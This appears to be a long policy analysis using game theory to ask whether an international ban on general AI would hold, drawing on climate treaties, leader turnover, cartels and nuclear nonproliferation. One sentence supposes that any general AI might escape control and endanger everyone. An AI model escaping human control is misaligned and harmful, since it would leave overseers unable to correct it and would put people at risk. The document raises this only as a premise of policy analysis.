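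Conconi and colleagues treat last-term leaders and autocrats as equally patient because they assume leaders care about the country just as much after leaving office (w = 1). If w is lower, last-term leaders are less patient than autocrats. At w = 0.2, an elected leader in the final year of a last term has a multiplier of 3.8, while a monarch has 10.7. This comparison is the strongest case for the view that autocrats are more patient.

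Elections may protect an AI ban less well than they prevent wars. Voters can see a war, but they might not learn of a secret training program for years, and they might approve if it gave their country a lead. Elections would then fail to deter a breakout and might even encourage one. A ban also requires both leaders to be willing to comply. In the model, a democracy paired with an autocracy needs as much patience as two autocracies do, so American elections would not make up for the lack of elections in China.

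Seeking re-election can also make leaders more short-sighted. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that incumbents underinvest in costly policies with future returns because they want to look capable before the next vote. Monitoring a ban is such a policy, since the government funds it now and benefits mainly later. Conconi and Sahuguet add that if voters judge mostly by recent events, leaders may collude to help each other win re-election, and term limits can then improve cooperation. For instance, two elected governments might overlook each other's small violations until after their elections.

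### Punishing the leader instead of the country

A rival can aim its punishment at the leader who cheated. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, study a strategy in which a country refuses to cooperate with such a leader but starts afresh with the successor. In one of their examples, King Hussein of Jordan refused to enforce sanctions against Iraq after the Gulf War, and the Gulf states cut economic ties for the rest of his reign. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although Jordan's policies had barely changed.

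This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who breaks an agreement, even if they liked the violation, because replacing the leader restores cooperation. Removal is worthwhile for them if it costs no more than δ(C − R)/(1 − δ), which is 28.5 in the running example with δ at 0.95. A leader who would certainly lose office after a violation complies if

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − C + Z)

If office is worth 5 a year, the threshold is 0.12, well below the 0.32 for grim trigger. McGillivray and Smith also show that the two sides have no reason to cancel this punishment, since the violator's citizens can end it by changing leaders.

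It works only if citizens can replace both leaders without too much difficulty. If either leader is too hard to remove, the threshold goes back to 0.32, which is a serious limit for a treaty between the United States and China.

Restoring cooperation when a new leader takes office is also risky if the violation brought a lasting advantage. In the model, the offending country keeps what it gained by cheating and regains full cooperation as soon as it has a new leader. After an AI breakout, the new leader would inherit the country's lead in AI, so a change of leader alone would not restore the balance. McGillivray and Smith leave open whether the responsible party is the leader, a political party or a whole bureaucracy. If an agency had run the secret program, dismissing the president might not reassure other countries.

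### New leaders and inherited promises

A change of leader can unsettle a ban even if nobody has broken it. If the leaders of two countries each have an 80 percent chance of staying in office through the year, at least one of the countries gets a new leader in 36 percent of years.

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models a rival who doesn't know how firm a new leader is. The rival is tempted to press for concessions in case the newcomer is weak, and a weak newcomer has reason to act tough because giving in once would invite further demands. Wu, Licht and Wolford tested the idea in *Same as the Old Boss* on disputes between rival states from 1918 to 2007, and found that disputes became less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office. Licht told Binghamton University that the situation is a trap because both leaders would prefer to avoid a real conflict. Under a ban, a rival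 might test a new leader with a disputed inspection or an unexplained cluster of chips, and the new leader might retaliate where an experienced one would ask for more evidence.

New leaders may also feel less bound by an inherited agreement. Goemans and colleagues reexamined 122 crises between countries that had clashed before. Leaders who started a new crisis after taking part in the previous one refused any compromise in 72 percent of cases without an earlier settlement and 41 percent of cases with one. For leaders who had not taken part in the previous crisis, the figures were 53 and 43 percent. That difference could easily be chance, but there were fewer than 50 such crises, so the study might have missed a modest effect. A leader can also reject a predecessor's agreement, as Trump did in 2018 when he left the nuclear deal that Barack Obama's government had made with Iran.

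The prospect of a hostile successor can cause conflict before they take office. In *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018), a foreign state knows that the current leader wants peace but attacks anyway, to lock in terms that a more hawkish successor would otherwise undo. A state under a ban could similarly break out of it because polls in the rival country favor a hawkish challenger, so the ban needs terms that the rival's opposition would also accept.

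### When a short tenure protects the ban

A breakout that brings gains only after years of work is worth little to a leader who will probably have left office by then. Suppose a secret program costs a state an extra 0.6 a year while it runs, the difference between Gan's costs of advancing and of holding back. Once finished, the program has a one-in-five chance of winning the state 10 a year, and otherwise a permanent race begins. The state's average payoff from then on is 2.8 a year, slightly above the 2.5 it gets from the ban.

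With δ at 0.95, a state that never changed hands would start this program if it took no more than about eight years. The limit falls to three years for a leader with s at 0.8 and w at 0.2, and to a year and a half if w is zero. All three limits would be lower if they included the risk of discovery along the way.

How much short tenure protects the ban depends on how slow a breakout is. By Gan's equations, a secret program might need about four years, the length of an American presidential term, to reach AI better than top human experts. A leader with an 80 percent chance of staying in office each year has only a 41 percent chance of still being there after four. But the same program might overtake a paused rival in a year or less. Nearly any leader could expect to still be in office by then, so short tenure would offer little protection against a fast breakout.

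Other violations bring gains immediately and punishment later, which makes them more attractive to leaders who will soon leave office. Suppose cheating brings the extra 0.7 every year until the rival discovers it, and an equal race then begins. With δ at 0.95, a permanent government would still comply if discovery took 22 years. The leader with w at 0.2 would comply only if discovery took no more than 11 years, and the leader with w at zero only if it took no more than four. A government commits this kind of violation when it quietly allows companies to sell slightly illegal systems, since the companies earn money immediately and a later government faces the consequences.

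Agencies can also keep a secret program going when leaders change. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a large hidden program for about two decades, under several leaders. The relevant time horizon for such a program may be that of the officials who run it.

### What can lengthen a government's horizon

A political party usually outlasts its leaders. Alesina and Spear's *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* treats a party as a series of politicians with short careers, whose personal interests can conflict with those of the party's later candidates. Transfers between these generations can reduce the conflict. For example, a party might offer posts or public honors to former leaders whose decisions served it well. If this raised w from 0.2 to 0.5 for a leader with s at 0.8, the multiplier would rise from 6.3 to 11.1, about the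 same as a monarch's.

In a one-party state, the party may also restrain its leader directly. According to *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes*, one-party regimes last about as long as electoral democracies, which have a half-life of 17 years. A party that expected to rule that long, and cared about nothing afterward, would have a multiplier of 10.4. The benefit disappears if one person dominates the party.

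Legislators with long terms can take a longer view, at least until an election approaches. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, by Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, examines votes on major American trade bills since the early 1970s. Senators, who serve six years, supported liberalization more often than members of the House, who serve two. The difference vanished for senators facing election at the same time as the House. If leaving a ban required the Senate's consent, one election would rarely be enough to end it, because only a third of the seats are contested at a time. American presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without such a vote. But in 2023 Congress barred them from leaving NATO without the approval of either the Senate or Congress as a whole, and it could protect an AI treaty in the same way.

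Civil servants and engineers can slow a violation. If training a forbidden model were a crime, a leader who wanted a secret breakout would need many people to break the law, and any of them could refuse or inform inspectors. The prospect of delay can also deter a leader from starting. In the example above, the leader with w at 0.2 would start a two-year program, but not if resistance would stretch it to four years. These protections are weaker where the leader controls the courts and the security services.

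A leader may even sign a treaty to restrain successors. The leader with s at 0.8 and w at 0.2 values next year's payoff at 80 percent of this year's, but a payoff in year 20 at 94 percent of one in year 19. Such a leader is impatient about decisions made now and much more patient about those that successors will make. In Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, this kind of inconsistency increases the number of countries that sign environmental agreements, especially when politics is unstable and polarized. The increase is larger when a country's conduct has little effect on others, which is not true of general AI.

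Leaders can sign a treaty to bind their successors, but each successor still has to decide whether to comply. Domestic penalties for a violation help most if they fall on the leader quickly. In the running example, an immediate political penalty of 0.7 would be enough to deter a leader who cared about nothing beyond this year. If the temptation were 10, deterring the leader with w at 0.2 would take a penalty of only 0.5, because the threat of a race provides the rest of the deterrence, but deterring the leader with w at zero would take a penalty of more than 5. Yearly benefits that stop after a violation, such as trade, could make up part of that difference.

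## How many states would stay in by choice?

The models so far have mostly involved two states, but other states may be able to build general AI. Each of those others could stay out of the ban and still benefit from the safety that the members' restraint provides. Economists have studied this kind of free riding since the early 1990s, mainly for treaties on pollution. They ask which group of signatories would hold together if every state could freely join or leave.

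A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability).

### The more a treaty could achieve, the fewer join

*A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) starts with a simple case. A state that restrains itself loses c, and every state, including that one, gains b. Because b is smaller than c, no state restrains itself alone. States first choose whether to join a coalition, and its members then decide together whether to restrain themselves. If k members restrain themselves, each gets kb − c, so they go ahead only if kb is at least c. The stable coalition has the smallest k that meets this condition.

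If c is 1 and b is 0.3, four states stay in by choice, and each gets 0.2. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they stop too, and the state that left gets nothing. A fifth state would get 0.5 by joining but gets 1.2 by staying out. If b is 0.6, only two states stay in. The table assumes 20 states.

| Benefit to each state (b) | Stable number of members | Total gain if all 20 take part | Total gain from the stable treaty |
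|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 220 | 22 |

Doubling b from 0.3 to 0.6 more than doubles what the states could gain together, but it halves the number that join. When each state's restraint does more good, a smaller group can gain enough from its own treaty to make it worthwhile, and the other states can benefit from that group's restraint without joining. The treaty attracts nearly all the states only when full cooperation would gain them very little.

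### Barrett's two models

The best-known statement of this result is Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which concluded from two models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

In an example published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, countries choose how much to cut pollution as well as whether to sign a treaty. There are ten identical countries, and each one's costs rise with the square of its cuts. Three of them sign. Each signatory cuts pollution by 120 units and each outsider by 40. The treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. A fourth country would get 5,600 as a member and 6,200 as an outsider. If a member leaves, the others cut less, which punishes it. But they reduce their cuts only as far as suits them, which is too little to keep a fourth member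 in.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the number of signatories ranges from none to every state. In one example from Osmani and Tol's *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (2006), five of ten countries sign, but full cooperation would have raised the total benefit by less than 2 percent.

Barrett's other model is a repeated game. With the costs and benefits of the ten-country example, FAO shows that a grim trigger can hold any number of countries in a treaty if δ is at least one-half. Barrett therefore added the requirement that the punishment be renegotiation-proof, so that the parties would not all rather cancel it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a version simple enough to work by hand. After a violation, the violator must restrain itself while all the others stop. Each of the others then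 gets b, from the violator's restraint. If they forgave the violation, each would get Nb − c, where N is the number of states. They are willing to punish only if

N ≤ 1 + c/b

When c = 1, this allows four states if b = 0.3 and two if b = 0.6, the same numbers as before. With 20 states and b = 0.3, each state that punishes would get 0.3 instead of 5, so the threat to punish isn't credible.

Adding a third state changes the running example in a similar way. By Gan's arithmetic, three equal states sharing control get 1.9 each a year under the ban. If one cheats and then pauses while the other two advance, those two get only 1.0 each, assuming two advancing states bring the usual 40 percent risk. They would therefore rather forgive the violation, whereas the injured state in a two-state ban gained from the same penance.

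A treaty could get around this limit by having fewer states punish. Suppose that, among 20 states with b at 0.3 and δ at 0.9, three designated states drop their restraint for one year after a violation. The violator gained 0.7 by cheating and loses 0.9 a year later, so cheating leaves it worse off. The three punishers each get 5.1 instead of 5, so they would refuse to cancel the punishment even if the others asked them to. This kind of punishment might be tolerable in a pollution treaty, but under an AI ban it would mean allowing three states to build general AI.

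The pessimism about treaties among many states may also apply less to AI. Perhaps only a few states could build general AI soon, and those are the ones that would give up most by joining. A state with no prospect of building it gives up very little, so it might join out of self-interest. Barrett sees something like this in the Montreal Protocol. The benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large relative to the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The harder task was bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

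### Corrections and larger coalitions

Later work made the first model's results more pessimistic in some cases and less in others. Barrett's equations allowed countries to cut pollution so far that production would have to be negative. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza describe two corrections from 2006 in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis found that at most four countries sign if the solution keeps every country's emissions above zero. Rubio and Ulph found that larger coalitions can be stable when some emissions reach zero and can't fall further.

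In Diamantoudi and colleagues' model, countries choose production and clean-up separately. Large coalitions form when clean-up is cheap, but each country would then do nearly as much without a treaty. They conclude that it is no longer a paradox that large treaties achieve so little.

A more hopeful reply is that countries can negotiate more than once. In the dynamic version of Kováč and Schmidt's simple case, countries that fail to sign this year can try again next year, and a signed treaty is permanent. The condition for a stable coalition becomes

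c/b ≤ k < c/b + 1/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.9, any number of members from 4 to 13 can be stable if b is 0.3, and any number from 2 to 11 if b is 0.6. Thirteen can be stable because, if one expected member refused to sign, the other 12 would wait for it. Signing without it would give each of them 2.6 a year, worth 26 today. Waiting a year for it to join would give each of them 2.9 a year from then on, worth 26.1 today. The state that refused therefore gains nothing by refusing. With 14 expected members, if one refused, the other 13 would sign at once, and it could benefit from the ban without joining.

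This result depends on what countries expect, so if they expect a treaty of four, four will join. It also depends on patience. For the leader in the previous section who cares only about time in office (an effective discount factor of 0.76), the largest stable coalition falls from 13 to 7. Kováč and Schmidt treat a signed treaty as binding, so their model covers which countries would join but not why they would comply.

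Another way to get a large coalition is to ask less of its members. In Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, members count one another's welfare at only a fraction of their own. The smaller that fraction, the more countries join. With a finite time horizon, membership also grows over time. These looser agreements end sooner, but they leave countries better off than small, demanding ones.

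For climate policy, a looser treaty that more countries would join is a real alternative, since a country that cuts emissions by half as much still does some good. A loose AI treaty might, for example, limit only the largest training runs and attract more governments. But if it only slightly delayed general AI in any member state, the extra members would do little to make up for that.

### When one breakout undoes everyone's restraint

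Cuts in emissions add up, so the world gets 95 percent of the benefit if 19 of 20 equal polluters comply. But if one of 20 capable states builds general AI despite a ban, the other 19 may have only delayed it by complying.

In the extreme case, each state loses c by restraining itself, and every state gains B if all comply but nothing if even one does not. If one state openly refuses, the others stop too, because they would lose c and gain nothing. The refusing state then gets 0 instead of B − c, so every state wants to take part as long as B exceeds c, however many states there are. Setting c at 1 and B at 6 gives 20 states the same gain from full cooperation as a b of 0.3, but the stable coalition rises from 4 members to 20. A larger B now makes membership more attractive instead of shrinking the coalition.

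The difference is in how the other states respond to a holdout. When benefits add up, 19 states with b at 0.3 would still get 4.7 each without the twentieth, so they can't credibly threaten to abandon the treaty. They can in the all-or-nothing case, where each state is pivotal because the whole treaty depends on its participation. A state that can't yet build general AI isn't pivotal, so this incentive to join would apply to it only later, if at all.

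Being pivotal doesn't remove the need for trust, because universal refusal is also stable. In the trust dilemma described earlier, with T at 2.2 and S at 0.4, a state kept the ban if it was at least two-thirds sure that its one rival would comply. With several rivals, it must be at least that sure that all of them will comply. If the payoffs stay the same and the state judges each rival independently, it needs the following confidence in each.

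| Capable states | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 98% |

It is unclear how closely AI fits the extreme case. It fits well if any general AI would escape control and endanger everyone, or would let its owner dominate everyone else. It fits less well if a lone project is safer than a crowded race, as Gan assumes, or if the other states could still contain a violator.

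### Joining is easier than complying

The pollution models also omit most of the incentive to leave an AI ban. A country that leaves a climate treaty saves the cost of its cuts, whereas a state that breaks an AI ban alone may win a prize it doesn't share.

If A openly refuses to join, B sees this and races as well, so A gets 1.0 instead of 2.5. Both states therefore sign, and in this narrow sense the coalition of two is stable. But if A signs and then cheats before B can respond, it gets 3.2.

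Barrett argues that a treaty that deters states from leaving needs no further measures to make them comply, because the worst a violator can do is behave like an outsider. He was responding to a dispute among scholars of international law and politics. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states comply with treaties largely because international law expects them to, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered that states comply because they mostly avoid demanding treaties. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) calls the record of compliance exemplary and considers free riding the hardest problem to fix.

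That argument requires the other members to see a violation as clearly as they would see a withdrawal. They often can with pollution, but a secret violator of a ban on general AI may do far more harm than an open outsider, because the others keep complying while it builds a lead. A large number of signatories would therefore be little evidence that an AI ban would last.

### A catastrophe at a known line

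Barrett later found a case in which self-interest alone can sustain a large treaty. In Barrett (2013), *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, every country suffers a large loss if total emissions cuts fall short of a threshold. If countries know exactly where the threshold is and the loss is big enough, each prefers to do its share when the others do theirs. The threat of catastrophe then enforces the treaty, which only has to coordinate the countries and can have full participation.

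In the main example, 20 countries must together cut emissions by 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. Each country's share is 30 units, at a cost of 450. A country that makes only the small cut that is best for it individually saves 449.5 but gives up 29 in ordinary benefits. It therefore does its full share if it would lose more than the difference, 420.5, in the catastrophe. If the size of that loss is uncertain, the country still does its share as long as the expected loss is above 420.5.

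Doubt about the threshold does matter, because a country that does slightly less then makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. Barrett calculates how large the loss must be for countries to remove the risk completely, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range. The last column below is recalculated from the paper's formula for a country's best response.

| Threshold | Loss that makes this worthwhile for all together | Loss at which each does it by choice, in Barrett's table | The same, recalculated |
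|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 113 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 153 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

Barrett's figures imply that even slight uncertainty ruins coordination, but they appear to be too high. With a range of 590 to 610, each country must cut 30.5 units to remove all risk. The last unit costs it 30.5, brings 1 in ordinary benefits, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, so a catastrophic loss of 590 is enough to justify that unit. Wide uncertainty is still very damaging. With a range of 450 to 750, the loss needed for countries to act by choice is about 70 times the loss that would make the effort worthwhile for them collectively.

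### What people do near an uncertain threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

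In some groups the students knew that they needed 150 chips. In others, the number was set between 100 and 200 by a spinning wheel after they had bought their chips. These groups could remove all risk by buying 200, which would have been best for them collectively. But an extra €1 chip was worth €2 to the group and only €0.20 to the student who bought it. The chip paid the student €0.05 and reduced the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth another €0.15.

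When groups knew the threshold, 18 of 20 avoided the loss. Each failure happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When groups didn't know the threshold, 16 of 20 were certain to lose, and the other four also lost, after facing at least an 80 percent chance of it. Groups bought about 153 chips on average when they knew the threshold and 79 when they didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20 in some groups, made no significant difference.

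The students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips instead of 150, and pledged slightly more. Most of them then bought less than they had pledged. Governments' ambitious statements about AI safety may be similarly poor evidence of what they would do.

These students could exchange numbers, but players in an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Barrett discusses, could not communicate. Although those players knew the threshold, only five of ten groups reached it.

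A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested 500 students to see how much uncertainty people can tolerate. A student who withholds a €1 chip saves €0.95, because contributing it would have returned €0.05. If the possible thresholds span r chips, withholding one adds 1/r to the chance of losing €15. Doing one's share therefore pays only if r is at most 15.8. The results changed sharply at about that point.

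| Chips needed | Groups of 10 that removed all risk | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups with a range of 145 to 155 still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. So the threshold need not be exact, which fits the recalculated figures better than it fits Barrett's table.

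### Where is the line for AI?

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it threatens everyone. If a treaty let states develop AI up to the suspected danger point, each could reason that going slightly further would probably be harmless. Even a complete ban needs a definition of where general AI begins, and governments could use the same reasoning to go slightly past that boundary.

The stakes are much higher than €15, which helps deter oversteps. For a government with δ at 0.9, the ban in the running example is worth 25. Suppose an overstep brings a single gain of 0.7 but might cause an immediate catastrophe, after which the state gets nothing. The government refrains if it thinks the overstep adds at least a 2.7 percent chance of catastrophe. If the gain of 0.7 comes every year, it refrains only if the added chance is at least 22 percent. Suppose the danger point is equally likely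 to lie at any of ten steps above the legal limit. The first step then adds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which is enough to deter an overstep for the single gain but not for the yearly one.

A treaty can also set its own threshold. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is precise, though nobody thinks that disaster begins exactly there. For it to work like the known threshold in the experiments, the parties would have to attach a large and definite consequence to crossing it. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a treaty that attempts this. If its members cannot agree on a remedy for a violation, any one of them can give notice and end the whole agreement nine months later. Every member would lose if the agreement ended, so each has a strong reason to comply.

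An AI ban could include such a clause, with a race as the consequence. The threat would be believable after a large breakout, when the other states' restraint no longer protected them. After a small overstep, the ban would still be worth 2.5 a year to every member, so they would probably look for a reason to keep it.

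## What changes when new states become able to build general AI?

A ban that begins with two states able to build general AI may later have to restrain five or ten, because chips get cheaper and methods spread. The coalition models treat the number of states as fixed and calculate how many would join. An indefinite ban on general AI must also hold each time another state becomes able to build it.

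### The most tempted state decides

The ban holds only if every capable state prefers to comply, so it depends on the state most inclined to cheat. New capable states increase the temptation to cheat even if all states are alike. In Gan's arithmetic, if a race carries a 40 percent risk however many states join it, C and R fall as more states share control, but T stays at 3.2.

| Capable states | C | R | Temptation (T − C) | Lowest δ at which a permanent race deters cheating |
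|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.28 | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 2.14 | 0.68 |

A real newcomer would probably start with less than an even share. Suppose a third state has 5 percent of strategic control under the ban but expects a third of it in an open race. Its C is 0.88, so it complies only if δ is at least 0.89. The two founders, who share the other 95 percent, need a δ of only 0.30. Even the leader described earlier who gives some weight to the years after leaving office, and whose effective discount factor is 0.86, would cheat if governing the newcomer.

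### Who cheated, and who suffers from the response

When only two states can build general AI, each knows that the other committed any violation it didn't commit itself. With more states, they might learn from a leaked model that somebody has cheated, but not who. In the running example, with δ at 0.9, a cheater gains 0.7 and loses 1.71 if it is punished with the one-year penance, so the penance deters cheating only if it falls on the cheater at least 41 percent of the time. With three equally likely suspects, punishing one at random would hit the cheater only a third of the time, which isn't enough to deter cheating.

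More states also mean more false alarms. If each state has a 2.5 percent chance of setting one off in a year, ten states will set off at least one in 22 percent of years. A ban that ended at the first alarm would last about four and a half years on average with ten states, compared with 20 years with two.

A race punishes every state, and in the ten-state example each of the nine compliant states loses as much per year as the violator. Members might therefore prefer to ignore a weak newcomer's breakout. With the two-state payoffs, a member gets 1.0 by racing, 2.5 if it waits and the breakout fails, and 0.6 if it waits and the breakout succeeds, so it does better by waiting unless the breakout is at least 79 percent likely to succeed. A newcomer that knows this has little reason to fear a race, so members need a response that mainly punishes the newcomer.

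### Who could enter

Finished models spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

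These figures show how soon a state can use a capable model, but not how soon it could build a better one. Building one takes chips, and even China has far fewer than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, and chip sales to estimate which chips it contains. They conclude that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

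A large gap matters much less under a ban than in a race, because a violator's rivals have stopped. At the speed assumed earlier for each H100, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to the disclosure by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A site with 10,000 H100s would need less than a year. At MIRI's rough price of $500,000 for 16 chips, those 10,000 would cost about $310 million, before buildings and power. Many governments could afford this, but they would also need someone willing to sell them the chips and staff who knew how to use them.

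### What would widen or narrow the circle

Better algorithms would most quickly increase the number of states able to build general AI. Suppose, for illustration, that training general AI would take 10^28 operations with today's methods. If the requirement kept falling sixfold a year, then after about two and a half years a site with 10,000 H100s could complete the training in one year. If a research ban slowed the improvement to 20 percent a year, as in the earlier calculation, reaching that point would take about 24 years. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

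Chip supply is easier to restrict. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from one company, ASML. Huawei is a possible second supplier, but in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

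Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has also shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds its supply. A ban could reverse that, because Chinese laboratories would need fewer chips, leaving Huawei some to export. American chip exports to China have a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

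A ban could stop new open-weight releases, but nobody can recall models already downloaded. Every state that later tried to build general AI would start from those models. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* limits further training of them, but it binds only the states that join.

### What cartels do about newcomers

Cartels have the same difficulty, since their high prices attract new firms. In a 1989 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, colluding firms use price wars to punish those who upset the arrangement. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) note that a newcomer's decision to enter depends heavily on how it expects established firms to respond. They suggest that Procter & Gamble may have stayed out of New York City partly because of its competition with the coffee brand Maxwell House.

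A cartel may be wise to start a price war against its first new competitor, even at a loss, to deter later ones. Admitting the newcomer would dilute the members' shares, and buying it off would encourage others to demand payment. States that enforce a ban on general AI can't respond in the equivalent way, by racing the first newcomer, because the race could itself produce general AI and end the ban.

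The expectation that new states will arrive can weaken an agreement before they do. Vasconcelos finds that cheating can become more attractive to a cartel's members when they expect entry, because the resulting price war delays new entrants. An AI race would not necessarily keep newcomers out, but a founder might still prefer to break out while it has only one rival. It would also give up less by ending restraint, since the arrival of a third equal state lowers C from 2.5 to 1.9.

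On the other hand, newcomers can make victory less valuable. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) studies price wars that can permanently bankrupt firms. Under some conditions, including no new entry, patient firms fight at once until at most one remains. The possibility of entry can make collusion easier, plausibly because a firm gains less by destroying a rival if another soon takes its place.

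The same may be true of a breakout. With δ at 0.9 and victory worth 10 a year, a state complied only if its chance of winning outright was at most 0.16. If a new rival had a one-in-five chance each year of ending the winner's dominance and starting a permanent race, that limit would rise to 0.44. The limit would rise only if the winner could not suppress later rivals, but a state with a decisive lead in general AI probably could.

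### Nonproliferation as collusion

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two explanations of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most states complied voluntarily, under a "grand bargain", because they preferred few nuclear powers to many. The United States and the Soviet Union acted as a cartel and coerced the states that wanted the bomb anyway, which was feasible only because there were few of them. The superpowers had to act together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other. Coe and Vaynman find support for this account in data on how the superpowers responded to states that failed to join or comply.

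Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models which states to reward for joining and which to punish for staying out. A state joins if the reward plus the sanction it avoids at least equals its gain from arming. States with little to gain, such as Mexico and Senegal, joined on the treaty's standard terms. Those with more to gain needed separate deals. For example, the United States stopped South Korea from buying a French plant that could have supplied plutonium. It threatened to withhold fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country. States with the most to gain stayed out, and some were punished.

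Paying newcomers to comply with an AI ban would soon become too expensive as their number grew. The newcomer with 5 percent of strategic control would gain 2.32 a year by building general AI alone if nobody responded, and each founder would lose 1.81. The two founders could afford to pay the whole 2.32, since they would otherwise lose 3.62 between them. Paying two such newcomers would require 4.64 a year, but the founders would lose only about 3.4 between them if either newcomer succeeded in building general AI. The founders therefore need most newcomers to join for their own reasons, as in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

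A ban on general AI would have one advantage over the NPT, because its founders would give up the technology too, whereas the NPT asked most states to give up weapons that five members kept. But India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. One successful holdout might be enough to defeat a ban on general AI.

Whether today's powers would collude is also uncertain. Coe and Vaynman emphasize the superpowers' trouble with their newly nuclear allies, but in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that strategic parity and Soviet fears about Germany did more to bring the superpowers together. If Nuti is right, collusion depended on circumstances that may not exist under an AI ban. Another reviewer recalls that Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, said of American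 objections to Pakistan's nuclear program that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Washington or Beijing might make the same exception for an ally's AI program. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing rivalry is already eroding the cooperation that supported nonproliferation.

### How the drafts treat outsiders

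MIRI's draft requires signatories to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to enforce the ban on outsiders, but does not require them to enforce it themselves. Its limits on training bind outsiders only through such measures, mainly control of hardware. Chip factories would have to close unless inspectors monitored them, and inspectors would also track and approve sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The version from *If Anyone Builds It* is stricter and denies outsiders any AI chips or chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

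An outsider that joined MIRI's agreement could keep supervised chips but would not gain a veto. The United States and China might remain the only members of the Executive Council. In the other version, 10 of the council's 15 seats are open to election, which may appeal more to a newcomer with something to bargain with.

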